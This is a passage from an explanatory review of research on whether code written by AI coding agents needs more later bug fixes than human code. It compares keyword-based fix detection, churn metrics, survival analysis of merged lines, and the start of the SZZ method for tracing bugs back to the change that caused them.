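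Searching commit messages for words like "fix" is also an unreliable way to find bug fixes. *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models* (König, Goldenits and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 34 Java projects in which people had checked which problem reports described bugs. The search flagged every commit whose message contained a form of "fix", "bug", "fixup", "fail" or "correct". On average, it found 39% of the bug fixes, and only 44% of the commits it flagged were bug fixes. The true share is probably somewhat higher than 44%, because the test counted a flagged bug fix as a mistake if nobody had linked it to a bug report.

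Language models that read the changed code did much better. The best all-round model found 75% of the fixes, but only 57% of the commits it flagged were fixes according to the checked labels.

Errors like these probably affect agents and people unequally, which may make them matter more. Khosravani and Mockus found bug-fix words in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, 1.32 times the rate for human commits in the same projects. The other two agents they examined also used these words more often than people did. If an agent's commits tend to follow its own earlier work, a keyword search will flag that work more often, whether or not it was defective.

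*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Developers who used AI opened more pull requests of every kind, so more bug fixes would follow an AI pull request even if it had no defects. He and colleagues therefore compared bug fixes with new features, which are not repairs. After an AI pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The differences were 0.3 percentage points within seven days and 0.6 within 14, both well within chance. He and colleagues regard this result as only suggestive because they had no data on which files each pull request changed.

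Kraishan used the loosest link, counting every later commit to the changed files over 90 days, whatever its purpose. Copilot's pull requests were followed by the fewest such commits of any group, including people's, and Codex's were followed by very slightly more than people's. Codex also had the highest rate of verified fixes, but Copilot's rate was not much lower than Devin's. A file may get few later commits because its code is sound or because nobody is working on it.

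### Fixes that cite or blame the earlier change

Some fixes mention the change they repair. When a pull request or commit on GitHub mentions an earlier pull request, GitHub adds a note to the earlier one's timeline. In *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix*, Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) collected these references for the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories. Only 1,412 of the pull requests (4.2%) had any. People made 1,922 of the 2,010 references, and agents made the other 88.

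The researchers read all 88 of the agents' references and 125 of the people's, 25 for each of the five agents. Of the agents' references, 46% were made to fix the earlier work, compared with 30% of the people's. People more often cited an agent's pull request because they were adding to it or updating it. The paper's title reflects this contrast, but people probably made far more of the fixes because they made so many more references. The percentages imply about 40 fixes by agents and, if the sample is typical, nearly 600 by people.

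This is the reverse of what Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. In a much smaller set of pull requests, they had about 183 fixes by the same agent and 72 by people. Agents evidently repair a lot of their own work without citing it, so a search for references misses most of their fixes. But GitHub's references also include pull requests and commits by people that AIDev leaves out. The large number of human fixes among them is another sign that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues missed many repairs by people. (AI tools helped with 56.6% of the references that Khemissi and colleagues count as human, so the line between the two groups is blurred.)

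A citation also doesn't prove that the faulty change had merged. Khemissi and colleagues included unmerged pull requests, and nearly all of Codex's and Devin's references to earlier agent work came within an hour, so some of these fixes may have corrected work still waiting for approval.

Developers occasionally blame an AI tool when they describe a fix in a commit message. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) searched public GitHub commits from January 2022 to October 2025 for messages that contained a word for repairing, a word for a problem, a phrase such as "caused by", and the name of an AI tool. These had to appear close together, with at most 20 characters between the phrase and the tool's name.

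Even this narrow search found 914 commits, of which 485 were false matches. In some of these, such as "fix issues reported by Copilot", the AI had found the problem rather than caused it. Another 131 commits were no longer accessible and 68 were duplicates. In the remaining 230, a developer was clearly repairing a fault in AI-written code.

One of these developers wrote "Fix bugs introduced by Copilot (and my poor review skills)". Copilot had called `selectRelevantChunks` where the program needed `selectChunks`. Both functions existed, and the developer had noticed a problem but misjudged what it was. Hardly any other record includes a reviewer's own account of overacceptance. In another case, Copilot updated a script to download a newer version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but invented the checksum used to verify the download, so the script would have rejected the correct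 file.

These messages can reveal AI code even when the original commit didn't label it. But they can't be used to calculate a rate, because the total number of AI changes is unknown and bug fixes that don't blame AI are missed. They also cover only defects that developers didn't catch before committing the code. Tufano and colleagues found 54 cases of a fundamentally wrong approach in conversations between developers and ChatGPT but only seven in commits, and they suggest that developers rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong.

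### Repairs that the searches miss

Thirty days is a short time in which to find a fault. Half of the verified fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week, so many were probably made by developers still working on the same code. Faults that only users would notice take longer to find, as the reverts at Sony Mobile showed.

The gap between agents and people seems to persist over a longer follow-up. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* tracked merged lines of code rather than pull requests. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The agents' rate was higher almost immediately after the merge and stayed higher. This makes it less likely that the gap in follow-up fixes comes entirely from the human pull requests missing from AIDev.

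The search also misses repairs made in other files, in pull requests of another type, or without a pull request. For example, the shop's developer could stop the crash by changing the product page's code to hide the rating whenever the function fails, or could correct the function in a pull request that redesigns the ratings feature.

These limits matter more for the comparison with people because developers may submit repairs differently when they use agents. A developer who uses an agent can give it each small fault as a separate task and get a separate pull request each time. Someone working by hand may include three small repairs in the next feature. The search could then find three fixes for the first developer and none for the second, although both corrected three faults. Nobody has measured how much of the gap comes from this difference. To do so, researchers would have to read every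 later change to the same code, whatever its label, and count the repairs in it.

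## What does code churn in AI-assisted repositories show?

Researchers measure churn by counting all rewriting and deletion of recent code, so they don't have to find or label bug fixes. The count includes repairs that nobody called a fix, but also changes that repair nothing.

### The same churn for two reasons

Popescu and colleagues use these two rates:

churn rate = churned lines ÷ total lines

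deletion rate = deleted lines ÷ total lines

Churned lines are lines that later commits change from their first version or add to the same files. Deleted lines are lines from the original commit that later commits remove. The total is the number of changed lines.

Suppose an agent's pull request adds 100 lines to the online shop for a panel that shows each product's average rating and number of reviews. Ten days after the merge, a developer rewrites 15 of these lines and deletes 5. As a share of the 100 added lines, the churn rate is 15% and the deletion rate is 5%.

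The developer may have been fixing a bug, such as the panel counting withdrawn ratings and so showing too many reviews. Or the panel may have worked as requested, and the developer rewrote the lines that drew whole stars because the team had always planned to add half stars the following week. The churn rate is the same in both cases, but the reviewer approved a faulty change only in the first.

Even if the developer had left the agent's lines untouched and added 15 new lines below them in the same file, the new lines would count as churned.

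### Agents' code in its first three weeks

Popescu and colleagues collected about 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. From the merged ones, they sampled 1,560 commits by people and 1,560 by each of five agents: Codex, Copilot, Claude Code, Devin and Google's Jules. They sampled repositories without stars as a separate group so that these wouldn't dominate the results. Then they checked what had happened to the code after three days, one week and three weeks.

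At all three points, agents' commits had a higher median churn rate and a slightly higher deletion rate than people's. People's commits were also more likely to survive intact. After three days, nearly half still had every line they had added, a larger share than for any agent.

These differences are statistically significant but small. The team measured them with Cliff's delta, which pairs every agent commit with every human one and subtracts the share of pairs in which the agent's value is lower from the share in which it is higher. For churn and deletion, delta ranged from about 0.04 to 0.29. If there are no ties, the agent's commit has the higher rate in 52 of every 100 pairs at 0.04 and about 65 at 0.29.

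Some of this rework may have happened before the merge. The team followed the first commit of each pull request because it is the clearest sample of an agent's own work. For Copilot, they followed the second, since the first is usually an empty placeholder. Later commits in the same pull request can change those lines, so the churn may include corrections of mistakes that reviewers caught. Oukay and colleagues' count of reverts probably includes such corrections too.

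The timing also suggests that much of the churn came from unfinished work. Agents' churn rates rose only slightly between three days and three weeks, so most of the rewriting happened within the first three days. Developers would produce this pattern if they were still working on a feature, but not if they were fixing faults that only users notice.

It is hard to tell which group the choice of commit favours. In the full collection, people's pull requests contained an average of 4.9 commits, Claude Code's 4.3 and Codex's 1.3, so people had more chances to rework their first commit before the merge. But Codex's first commit usually contained the whole change, and a large commit is less likely to survive intact. If every line had a 1% chance of changing, independently of the others, 82% of 20-line commits would survive intact but only 13% of 200-line commits. Size could also lower Claude Code's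 survival rate, since its median pull request changed 376 lines, compared with about 60 for people's.

Claude Code had the most extreme churn rates. Many of its commits had rates between 0.8 and 1, while most human commits had rates between 0 and 0.4. Popescu and colleagues suggest that formatting and documentation may be responsible, since close to half of Claude Code's pull requests edited Markdown files. New code may also have contributed, because added lines count as churned and agents' commits came with a larger net increase in code over the same weeks. The team did not study why the lines changed and left that for future work.

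### From GitClear's early warning to its 2026 data

Much of the public concern about churn began with GitClear, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work. Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, analysed 153 million changed lines from the company's customers and from popular open-source projects. They counted a line as churned if a developer reverted, removed or substantially revised it within two weeks. The churn rate was 3.3% in 2020, 3.6% in 2021, 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023. They projected 7.1% for 2024, about double the 2021 rate.

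Harding and Kloster described churn as changes that were incomplete or erroneous when submitted, and wrote of a rise in "mistake code". Their measure doesn't support this description, because it would also count the shop's planned half stars as churn.

Their evidence that AI caused the rise was also thin. They didn't know which lines AI had written, so they compared yearly churn with Copilot's prevalence, which they assumed was 0% in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. They found a correlation of 0.98, but two quantities that both rise over three years will usually correlate strongly, whatever the cause. For the 2024 projection, they had a GPT-4 model fit a curve to the earlier years.

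Churn has since stayed below that projection, even though AI use grew quickly. GitClear's *2025 AI Assistant Code Quality Report* (2025) noted a further increase in short-term churn. Later GitClear figures, in LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025), show a rate of 3.3% in 2022 and 5.1% in 2025. The first report gave a 2022 rate of 4.0%, so the two series are not directly comparable.

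In January 2026, GitClear finally published data that distinguished developers by how much they used AI. In *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, Harding (2026) combined GitClear's code measurements with usage records from Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code, covering 2,172 developer-weeks at commercial companies between September and December 2025. In the report's opening summary, Harding warns of "9x higher code churn" among AI users.

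The ninefold difference is in churned lines per week, not the share of code that churned. Regular AI users also wrote far more code that lasted, which GitClear measures with a score called Diff Delta.

| Developers' AI use | Churned lines per week | Lasting output per week (Diff Delta) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 221 |
| Regular | 87 | 938 |
| Heaviest ("power users") | 173 | 3,084 |

Harding averages several measures of output and finds that regular users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users, so their churn relative to output was about 2.2 times as high. For power users, the same calculation with Diff Delta as the output measure gives a ratio of only 1.3 or 1.4. This group was small, but the figures don't show churn relative to output continuing to rise with heavier AI use.

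The groups also differ in ways unrelated to AI. Harding points out that heavy users are more often senior engineers or start-up employees, and that people use AI more in weeks when they are already busy with new features. He found that regular users' output had risen by about 25% from a year earlier, far less than the fourfold gap between them and non-users. Differences in seniority, employer and workload may also explain much of the gap in churn.

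By this point, Harding no longer treated churn as a sign of mistakes. He listed several causes, including indecision about what the product should do, and left the relationship between churn and defects for later research. GitClear has a commercial interest in persuading companies to measure things like churn, and it offers discounts in the report to teams that contribute data. It therefore has a reason to present AI's effects as large and uncertain, though not necessarily as bad.

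GitClear's next study, with the software company GitKraken, covered 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplicated code rose by 81%, but Harding said churn had increased "only somewhat".

### Faros on churn, bugs and incidents

*The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports a much more alarming churn figure. It comes from Faros AI, which sells a platform for monitoring and managing software development with AI, and uses two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Churn was 861% higher in the high-use quarters, or 9.6 times as high.

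Faros defines churn as the number of lines deleted in a quarter, regardless of their age, divided by the number added. The company acknowledges that it can't tell whether developers were replacing poor AI code, clearing out old systems or improving code they had never liked. GitClear's data give some reason to doubt that developers were clearing out old systems, at least among GitClear's customers. LeadDev reports that changes to code more than a year old have fallen by 74% since 2023.

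The increase also seems too large to be typical. In GitClear's 2022 figures, developers deleted about one line for every two they added. If a team started there and its ratio of deleted to added lines rose 9.6-fold, it would delete almost five lines for each new one and soon have no code left. Teams that had previously deleted very little probably raised the average a lot.

Faros also counted bugs and incidents (failures in running systems), which indicate defects more directly than churn does. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, bugs per pull request by 28.7%, monthly incidents by 57.9% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%.

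The two incident figures are inconsistent. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request more than tripled, the number of merged pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros AI reports that each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests. If the number of developers stayed constant, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%. The averages may come from different sets of teams or weight the teams differently. Either way, the tripling does not reliably show what happened in a typical team.

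The bug figures are more consistent, but pull requests also became 51.3% larger on average. If these averages can be combined, bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. Faros says it has not yet checked whether the increase in bugs remains after accounting for size. The total number of bugs matters more than the rate per line to a company whose customers encounter the additional bugs, but the size of the changes matters a great deal when judging whether AI's code is worse than people's.

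The comparison has no control group, and a team's quarters of high AI use will mostly be later ones, so anything else that changed over the two years could have contributed. Faros also leaves out measures that had no statistically significant relationship with AI use. Its results mostly concern people working with AI tools, since agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own. Also, 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review, so some of the additional bugs may come from changes that no reviewer approved.

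Faros claims that quality fell even in companies with strong engineering practices. DX, which also sells engineering analytics, found more mixed results in its *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks research readout* (2026). The share of changes that cause failures had become more volatile, with some organisations still doing well and others getting worse.

### Projects before and after they adopt AI

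Academic researchers studying AI adoption have no product to sell, and one of their studies has a control group. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared 806 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar repositories that showed no sign of using it. They identified adopters by the configuration files that Cursor users can add to a project.

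Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopting ones:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

For example, suppose an automated checker's warnings rise from 100 to 150 in projects with Cursor and from 100 to 120 in similar projects without it. Cursor's estimated effect is then 30 of the 50 additional warnings. This estimate is correct only if warnings would have risen equally in both groups without Cursor, which can't be tested directly, although the groups' trends before adoption were similar.

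After adoption, developers added far more code for about two months, and then the increase disappeared. The lasting changes were a 30% rise in warnings from SonarQube, which searches code for possible problems, and a 42% rise in code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow. The increase in duplicated code was too small to distinguish from chance.

He and colleagues attribute much of the rise in warnings to the growing amount of code. A second analysis tracked how code size, warnings and complexity affected one another over time. In it, Cursor had no detectable effect of its own on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher. Neither measure counts actual bugs, since the checker raises false alarms and complex code can work correctly. The study did not measure churn or later fixes, so it can't show whether developers made more repairs.

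Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at repairs more directly in *From Conversation to Contribution*. They found projects whose developers had saved their conversations with AI coding tools in the repository. In 608 of these, the first saved conversation came after the project appeared on GitHub, so the researchers could compare the periods before and after that conversation. The conversations in the wider collection ran from September 2024 to March 2026.

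The average share of commits that fixed bugs rose from 9.6% to 16.9%, while average monthly commits fell from 19.2 to 7.7. Because total commits fell, the higher share does not necessarily mean that quality declined. If a project makes two fixes among 20 commits one month and two among ten the next, the share of fixes doubles although the number stays the same.

The team therefore modelled each project's monthly trend and checked whether it changed when AI use began. They found no reliable change in the number or share of bug-fixing commits. The share of automated checks that failed was also stable, at 29.1% before and 27.4% after. They conclude that code quality did not broadly decline. A set of 114 older and larger projects gave broadly similar results.

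This evidence is weaker than it may appear. Fang and colleagues had no control group, and they identified fixes unreliably, by words such as "fix" and "issue" in commit messages. Their model estimated an immediate 13.3% rise in bug-fixing commits, which could be due to chance, though a moderate increase remains possible. Most of the projects were young and had a single active contributor. As work on them slowed, the average time to resolve a reported problem rose from 10.5 to 29.4 days, and fewer people may have been running into faults.

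The two studies are compatible, because Cursor could make code more complicated without causing more repairs within a few months, or the repairs could come after the data ends. Fang and colleagues also describe a study by Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, which found lasting increases in warnings and complexity after projects adopted autonomous agents. There is fairly good evidence that AI adoption leaves projects with more complicated code, but little evidence from these before-and-after comparisons about how many defects it adds.

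### What churn can say about defects

Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "churn". The table applies five definitions to the shop's panel, where the agent added 100 lines and a developer rewrote 15 and deleted 5. Git records a rewritten line as one deletion and one addition, which affects the last two rows.

| Source | What it counts as churn | Result for the shop |
|---|---|---|
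| Popescu and colleagues | Lines changed in or added to the same files, divided by total lines | 15% (deletion rate 5%) |
| Harding and Kloster | Share of lines revised or removed within two weeks | 20% |
| Harding | Lines soon rewritten or deleted, per developer per week | 20 lines |
| Faros AI | Lines deleted in a quarter, divided by lines added | 17% |
| Fang and colleagues | Lines added plus lines deleted in a commit | 100 for the agent's commit, 35 for the developer's |

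None of these results depends on whether the developer was repairing a bug or adding half stars. To get from churn to repairs, a researcher needs one more number:

share of lines repaired = churn rate × share of churned lines that were repairs

Higher churn in agents' code points to more repairs only if repairs make up about as large a share of the rewriting as they do in people's code. Suppose developers soon rewrite 15% of agents' lines and 10% of people's. If repairs are 20% of the rewriting in agents' code and 30% in people's, then 3% of the lines needed repair in both groups. None of the churn studies here measured the share of repairs, and there are reasons to expect it to differ. For instance, developers often use agents on young projects, where they would be rewriting a lot of code anyway. Studies that record why each line changed can estimate the share.

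Even when the reasons for changes are unknown, churn puts an upper limit on repairs made by rewriting or deleting lines. If developers rewrote or deleted 5% of an agent's lines within two weeks, they repaired at most 5% that way in that time. The total number of defects could still be higher, because developers can fix some defects without changing the agent's lines, for example by adding a second check to the shop's rating function.

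Some faulty code may have low churn because its faults are hard to notice. In GitClear's 2026 data, code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause had become 47% more common. If an agent stopped the shop's page from crashing by hiding the rating whenever the calculation failed, some products would lose their ratings without any error message, and the developers might have no reason to revisit the code.

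## How long does merged machine-written code last, and why is it changed?

Researchers can separate repairs from other rewriting by tracking each merged line of code from the time its pull request merges until a later commit changes or deletes it, and then looking up why. They use methods from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment.

### Lines that outlast the study

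Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends, so researchers know only that these lines lasted at least that long. Statisticians call such lines censored. An estimate of how long code lasts will be too low if they are left out and too high if they are counted as permanent.

Suppose the shop's agent adds 100 lines at the start of January and another 100 at the start of May, and the researchers stop watching at the end of June. Within two months of each merge, developers change 10 lines of the new batch. By the end of June they have also changed 18 more of the January lines. That makes 38 of 200 lines, or 19%, but the researchers watched the May lines for only two months. The Kaplan–Meier method avoids this problem by calculating, for each period, the share of lines that survived among those still under observation. It then multiplies the shares:

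(180 ÷ 200) × (72 ÷ 90) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

So the best estimate is that developers change 28% of the lines within six months.

Researchers usually compare agents' code with people's by reporting a hazard ratio. The hazard on a given day is the share of still-unchanged lines that change that day. If 1 in 1,000 unchanged human lines changes on some day, and 1.5 in 1,000 unchanged agent lines do, the hazard ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that agents' lines change sooner than people's. The usual method, Cox regression, assumes that the ratio stays constant over time and gives a kind of average if it doesn't.

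With a constant hazard ratio of 1.5, the share of agents' lines that are changed is less than 1.5 times the share of human lines. The surviving share of agents' lines equals the surviving share of human lines raised to the power of the ratio. If 40% of human lines survive a year, 0.4^1.5, or about 25%, of the agents' lines do. The share changed is then 75% for agents and 60% for humans, or 1.25 times as large.

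Before coding agents existed, *Software evolution* (Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia, 2021) tracked lines of code in 89 open-source projects with at least ten years of history. The median line lasted about 2.4 years, and young lines were more likely to change than old ones. Studies of agents' code follow it for about a year at most, so they cover the period when a line is most likely to change but miss many of the eventual changes.

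### One line, several possible endings

If a developer deletes a line from the shop's ratings panel to make room for a new feature, nobody will later fix a bug in that line. When one outcome rules out the others like this, statisticians call them competing risks.

Suppose an agent adds 100 lines. In the first month, developers rewrite 30 of them for a new feature, and in the second month they change 7 of the other 70 to fix bugs. The bug fixes changed 7% of the original lines, or 10% of those left after the first month. A Cox model for bug fixes uses only the lines still present. Fine–Gray regression, a method for competing risks, keeps the rewritten lines in the denominator, so its ratio reflects the share of all merged lines changed to fix bugs.

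The choice of model can matter when agents and people work differently. If developers rarely rewrote agents' lines for new features, more of those lines would remain for someone to repair. A Fine–Gray model could then show more bug fixes in agents' code even if bugs appeared at the same rate.

### Similar upkeep, more repairs

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller tracked code in 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They chose projects with at least ten stars and sustained work by both agents and people, and identified agent commits by author names, email addresses and co-author lines. The average repository had 170 agent commits and 1,861 human commits.

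The researchers followed each added line through the later commits in order, updating its position whenever other changes moved it. When a commit touched the line, they provisionally marked that commit as the end of the line's life. They then used `git blame` to check whether the original line was really gone and which commit was responsible.

They also classified each later commit by purpose. A program scored the types of file the commit changed and the wording of its message title, including prefixes such as "fix:". If the scores were inconclusive, a language model classified the commit from its full message and file names. One of the researchers labelled 100 commits by hand to test the results. Agreement with the automated labels was 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

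Overall, agents' code needed about as much maintenance as people's. The hazard ratio for any change was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). At the end of the study, 75.8% of the agents' lines and 65.6% of the human lines were unchanged, but the agents' lines were younger on average and had had less time to change. The results differed greatly between projects, and agents' code fared relatively worse in projects that merged more pull requests without review.

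The reasons for the changes differed more. In the table, a Fine–Gray ratio above 1 means that agents' lines were more likely to be changed for that reason. Corrective maintenance includes bug fixes, security fixes and reverts. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does.

| Reason for the change | Ratio, agents to people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All corrective maintenance | 1.46 | 1.02 to 2.08 |
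| Bug fix | 1.45 | 1.02 to 2.07 |
| Security fix | 1.18 | 0.81 to 1.72 |
| Revert | 1.39 | 0.55 to 3.49 |
| New feature | 0.71 | 0.49 to 1.02 |
| Refactoring | 0.75 | 0.54 to 1.04 |
| Style and formatting | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.68 |

Agents' lines had a 46% higher rate of corrective maintenance and a 45% higher rate of bug fixing. Cox models gave similar figures, 49% and 51%, so the gap doesn't arise just because fewer agent lines were changed for other reasons. The absolute difference is small, with 13 more lines per 1,000 repaired after 180 days.

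The evidence for the gap is moderate. Both intervals only just exclude 1, and Xia and Miller tested five broad purposes, so the corrective result would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. But any unmarked AI code in the human group would tend to hide a real difference.

The intervals are wide because one commit often changes many lines in the same project, so a thousand lines provide much less information than a thousand separate cases. Rahman and colleagues calculated from their own dataset that treating lines as independent would make the interval for Devin about 50 times too narrow.

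Agents made close to half of the bug fixes to lines written by agents, and people made the rest. In the AIDev pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, the agent that wrote the original code also opened about 70% of the fixes. The lower figure here, from a search of every commit, supports the suspicion that AIDev leaves out many fixes by people.

### The following month, and the security scanners

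Xia and Miller also asked whether repairs accumulate as agents write more of a project. For each repository and month, they compared the share of commits that were corrective with the share of the code that agents had written by the end of the previous month. An additional 10 percentage points of agent code was associated with 8% higher odds that a commit was corrective. In a project where 20% of commits were corrective, 8% higher odds would raise that share to about 21%.

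The odds were 9% higher for commits by people alone, so the increase doesn't come only from agents correcting themselves. The model adjusts for the number of commits and for lasting differences between repositories. However, a project may use more agents and fix more bugs as it ages, so the two could rise together even if neither caused the other.

To check security, the team ran two scanners on the changed files before and after each commit. Semgrep, which searches source code for risky patterns, produced 14% more new findings per line in agents' contributions, and 51% more of high severity. OSV-Scanner, which looks for known vulnerabilities in outside packages, produced 10% more findings, and 15% more that were severe. But security fixes to agents' lines were not reliably more common, perhaps because many of the findings posed no real danger or developers had not dealt with them yet.

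### Code that lasted longer than people's

Rahman and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested the idea that agents' code is "disposable", meaning merged quickly and soon replaced. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev repositories. Developers merged these lines between late December 2024 and July 2025, and observation ended on 31 December 2025, so every line had at least five months to change. They left out generated files and copies of outside code, since developers tend to replace these all at once.

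When each pull request counted equally, developers had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of people's. The hazard ratio within repositories was 0.83, so agents' lines changed later. The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex. Devin's ratio was 0.95, too close to 1 to show a difference from people's code, although Devin's code merged after mid-May 2025 did last longer than people's. Overall, agents' and people's lines did not differ in the first two weeks, and most of the gap appeared after 90 days.

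If each line counts equally instead, the agents' advantage is no longer statistically significant, because a few very large pull requests dominate the result. Rahman and colleagues, who reanalysed the same code, found that a single pull request by Devin contained 36,537 lines, or 42% of all Devin's lines in the data, and that less than 5% of the lines in it changed. Leaving it out moved Devin's hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.42 in one comparison, although neither figure differs reliably from 1. Either way of counting can be right, depending on whether the question is about the average line or the average pull request.

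An earlier version of *Will It Survive?* reported a much larger gap, with 53.9% of agents' lines changed and 69.3% of people's. It seems to have tracked lines by number. If a developer inserts two lines at the top of the shop's file, the old line 10 becomes line 12, and a program checking line 10 will report a change that never happened. Rahman and colleagues checked about 300 lines by hand and estimated that only 36% of the changes such a program reported were real. The revised version tracks the line itself, so its smaller gap is more trustworthy.

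### Are the changes really repairs?

Rahman and Shihab found that 35.6% of the commits that changed code written by agents were corrective, compared with 32.5% for code written by people. They consider the reasons for change similar in both groups.

But agents' lines also changed less often. Multiplying each group's share of changed lines by its corrective share, as with churn, gives about 10.0% for agents (28.0% × 35.6%) and 11.2% for people (34.5% × 32.5%). The calculation is rough because the first share is of lines and the second is of commits, but it doesn't suggest that agents' code needed more repair, whereas Xia and Miller found that it did.

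Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers identified repairs. Rahman and Shihab searched commit messages for keywords, which could misclassify commits. When their program accepted parts of words, the security keyword "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. The share of preventive work was then 29.7% for agents' code and 18.8% for people's. Most of this difference was spurious, and matching whole words fixed the problem.

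A commit that its developer labels "fix" may not repair a bug. In the lingo.dev project, a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" changed 128 lines that Devin had written, but only to match the project's style rules. A program that classifies commits by prefix would count those 128 lines as bug repairs.

Rahman and colleagues tested several classifiers against 618 commits that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. Keyword rules agreed with those labels at a kappa of 0.38. Three language models that read the whole change reached between 0.69 and 0.72, about as high as agreement between two people. When the team applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, whether they found more corrective maintenance depended on the classifier.

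This makes the 46% figure less certain. Xia and Miller also report a kappa of 0.94, which is higher than two people usually reach on this task. Their 100 commits may have been unusually clear, or the person labelling them may have relied on the same message wording as the program. But their data are newer and cover more commits per project, so the gap could be real but absent from the pull requests of early 2025.

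### Can anyone tell in advance which code will change?

Rahman and Shihab trained models to predict, at the time of the merge, which files from agents' pull requests would later change. They scored each model by the chance that it ranked a file that later changed above one that didn't, where random guessing gives 0.5. A model that used the words in the code scored 0.70, and a simpler one that used only the file's size and recent changes scored 0.78.

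The models were barely better than guessing at predicting which lines within a file would change (0.546), and ranking the lines by length worked just as well. They were also poor at predicting when a file would change. A line's survival therefore seems to depend heavily on how often the code around it changes, which makes survival a weak measure of whether an agent wrote the line correctly.

### Warnings that stay in the code

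Researchers can also track suspected problems in code instead of individual lines. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,579 commits with marks of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. The data run to March 2026. They ran automatic code checkers on each changed file before and after the commit, and attributed a new warning to the commit only if it was on a line the commit had changed. Then they looked for the same warning in the project's latest version.

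Of the 464,900 warnings that could be followed, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. More than half of the warnings were less than three months old, so this figure doesn't estimate how many last permanently. But the surviving share varied little with age. It was 21.3% for warnings less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. Most of the warnings that disappear may do so early, while developers are still working on the code.

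Liu and colleagues searched commits on all branches, so the warnings they counted as resolved could include some that a reviewer caught before the merge and some on branches that nobody merged. They could also include warnings in files that developers later deleted for other reasons. The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether warnings from AI commits last longer than other warnings.

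In this collection, 89.3% of the warnings concerned "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. For example, a commit by Claude added an unused variable to Stirling-PDF, a tool for editing PDF files. The variable did no harm, and a maintainer removed it the next day. Two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand and judged 85.9% to be real issues, but a program with a real issue of this kind can still work correctly.

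Other warnings did identify bugs. In firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin passed on an undefined variable, `cache`, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. The maintainers took 42 days to fix it, so a search limited to 30 days would miss the fix. In Intel's librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant without defining it, and the fault stayed in the code for about three weeks.

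The checkers can also miss faults entirely. The shop's rating function divides by the length of a list, which is ordinary code, and most simple rules don't check whether the list can be empty after the blanks are removed.

### Why unchanged code may still be wrong

Suppose three of the agent's lines in the shop are still unchanged after a year, so all three count as survivors. One calculates an average correctly, and nobody has needed to change it. Another belongs to an export feature that no customer has ever used, so it might not work. The last miscounts withdrawn ratings, but the error is small and nobody has noticed.

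Developers may also leave code alone because they don't feel responsible for it or don't understand it well. Rahman and Shihab suggest that ownership may explain part of the difference between agents. A developer who starts a Copilot or Codex task usually reviews the result, while teams often delegate whole tasks to Devin. They did not measure ownership, so this explanation remains a guess.

How long code lasts also depends on what kind of code it is, and test code tends to change later. About 35.6% of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were in test files, compared with 24.1% of the lines people wrote. Adjusting for this did not remove the difference in survival, but the tasks could still differ in other ways.

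A project's version history doesn't show how often each line runs or whether its results are right, so researchers can't use it alone to distinguish correct code from code that nobody uses. Companies can record which parts of their own software customers use, and could limit survival comparisons to lines that run regularly. Even then, a fault that produces a wrong but believable number, such as a slightly inflated count of reviews, could remain for years.

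## Can a later bug be traced to the change that caused it?

Researchers can also work backwards from a fixed bug to the change that introduced it, which they call the bug-inducing commit. If an agent wrote that commit and a reviewer approved it, the approval may be a case of overacceptance. The usual method, SZZ, is named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who proposed it in 2005.

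### From the fix back to its cause

SZZ works in four steps:

1. Find a commit that fixed a bug, either through a linked bug report or by words such as "fix" in its message.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or altered. SZZ assumes that these lines caused the bug.
3. Run `git blame` on the version just before the fix, to find the commit that last changed each of those lines.
4. Filter the answers. For example, researchers often drop commits that developers made after somebody had reported the bug, because these can't have caused it.

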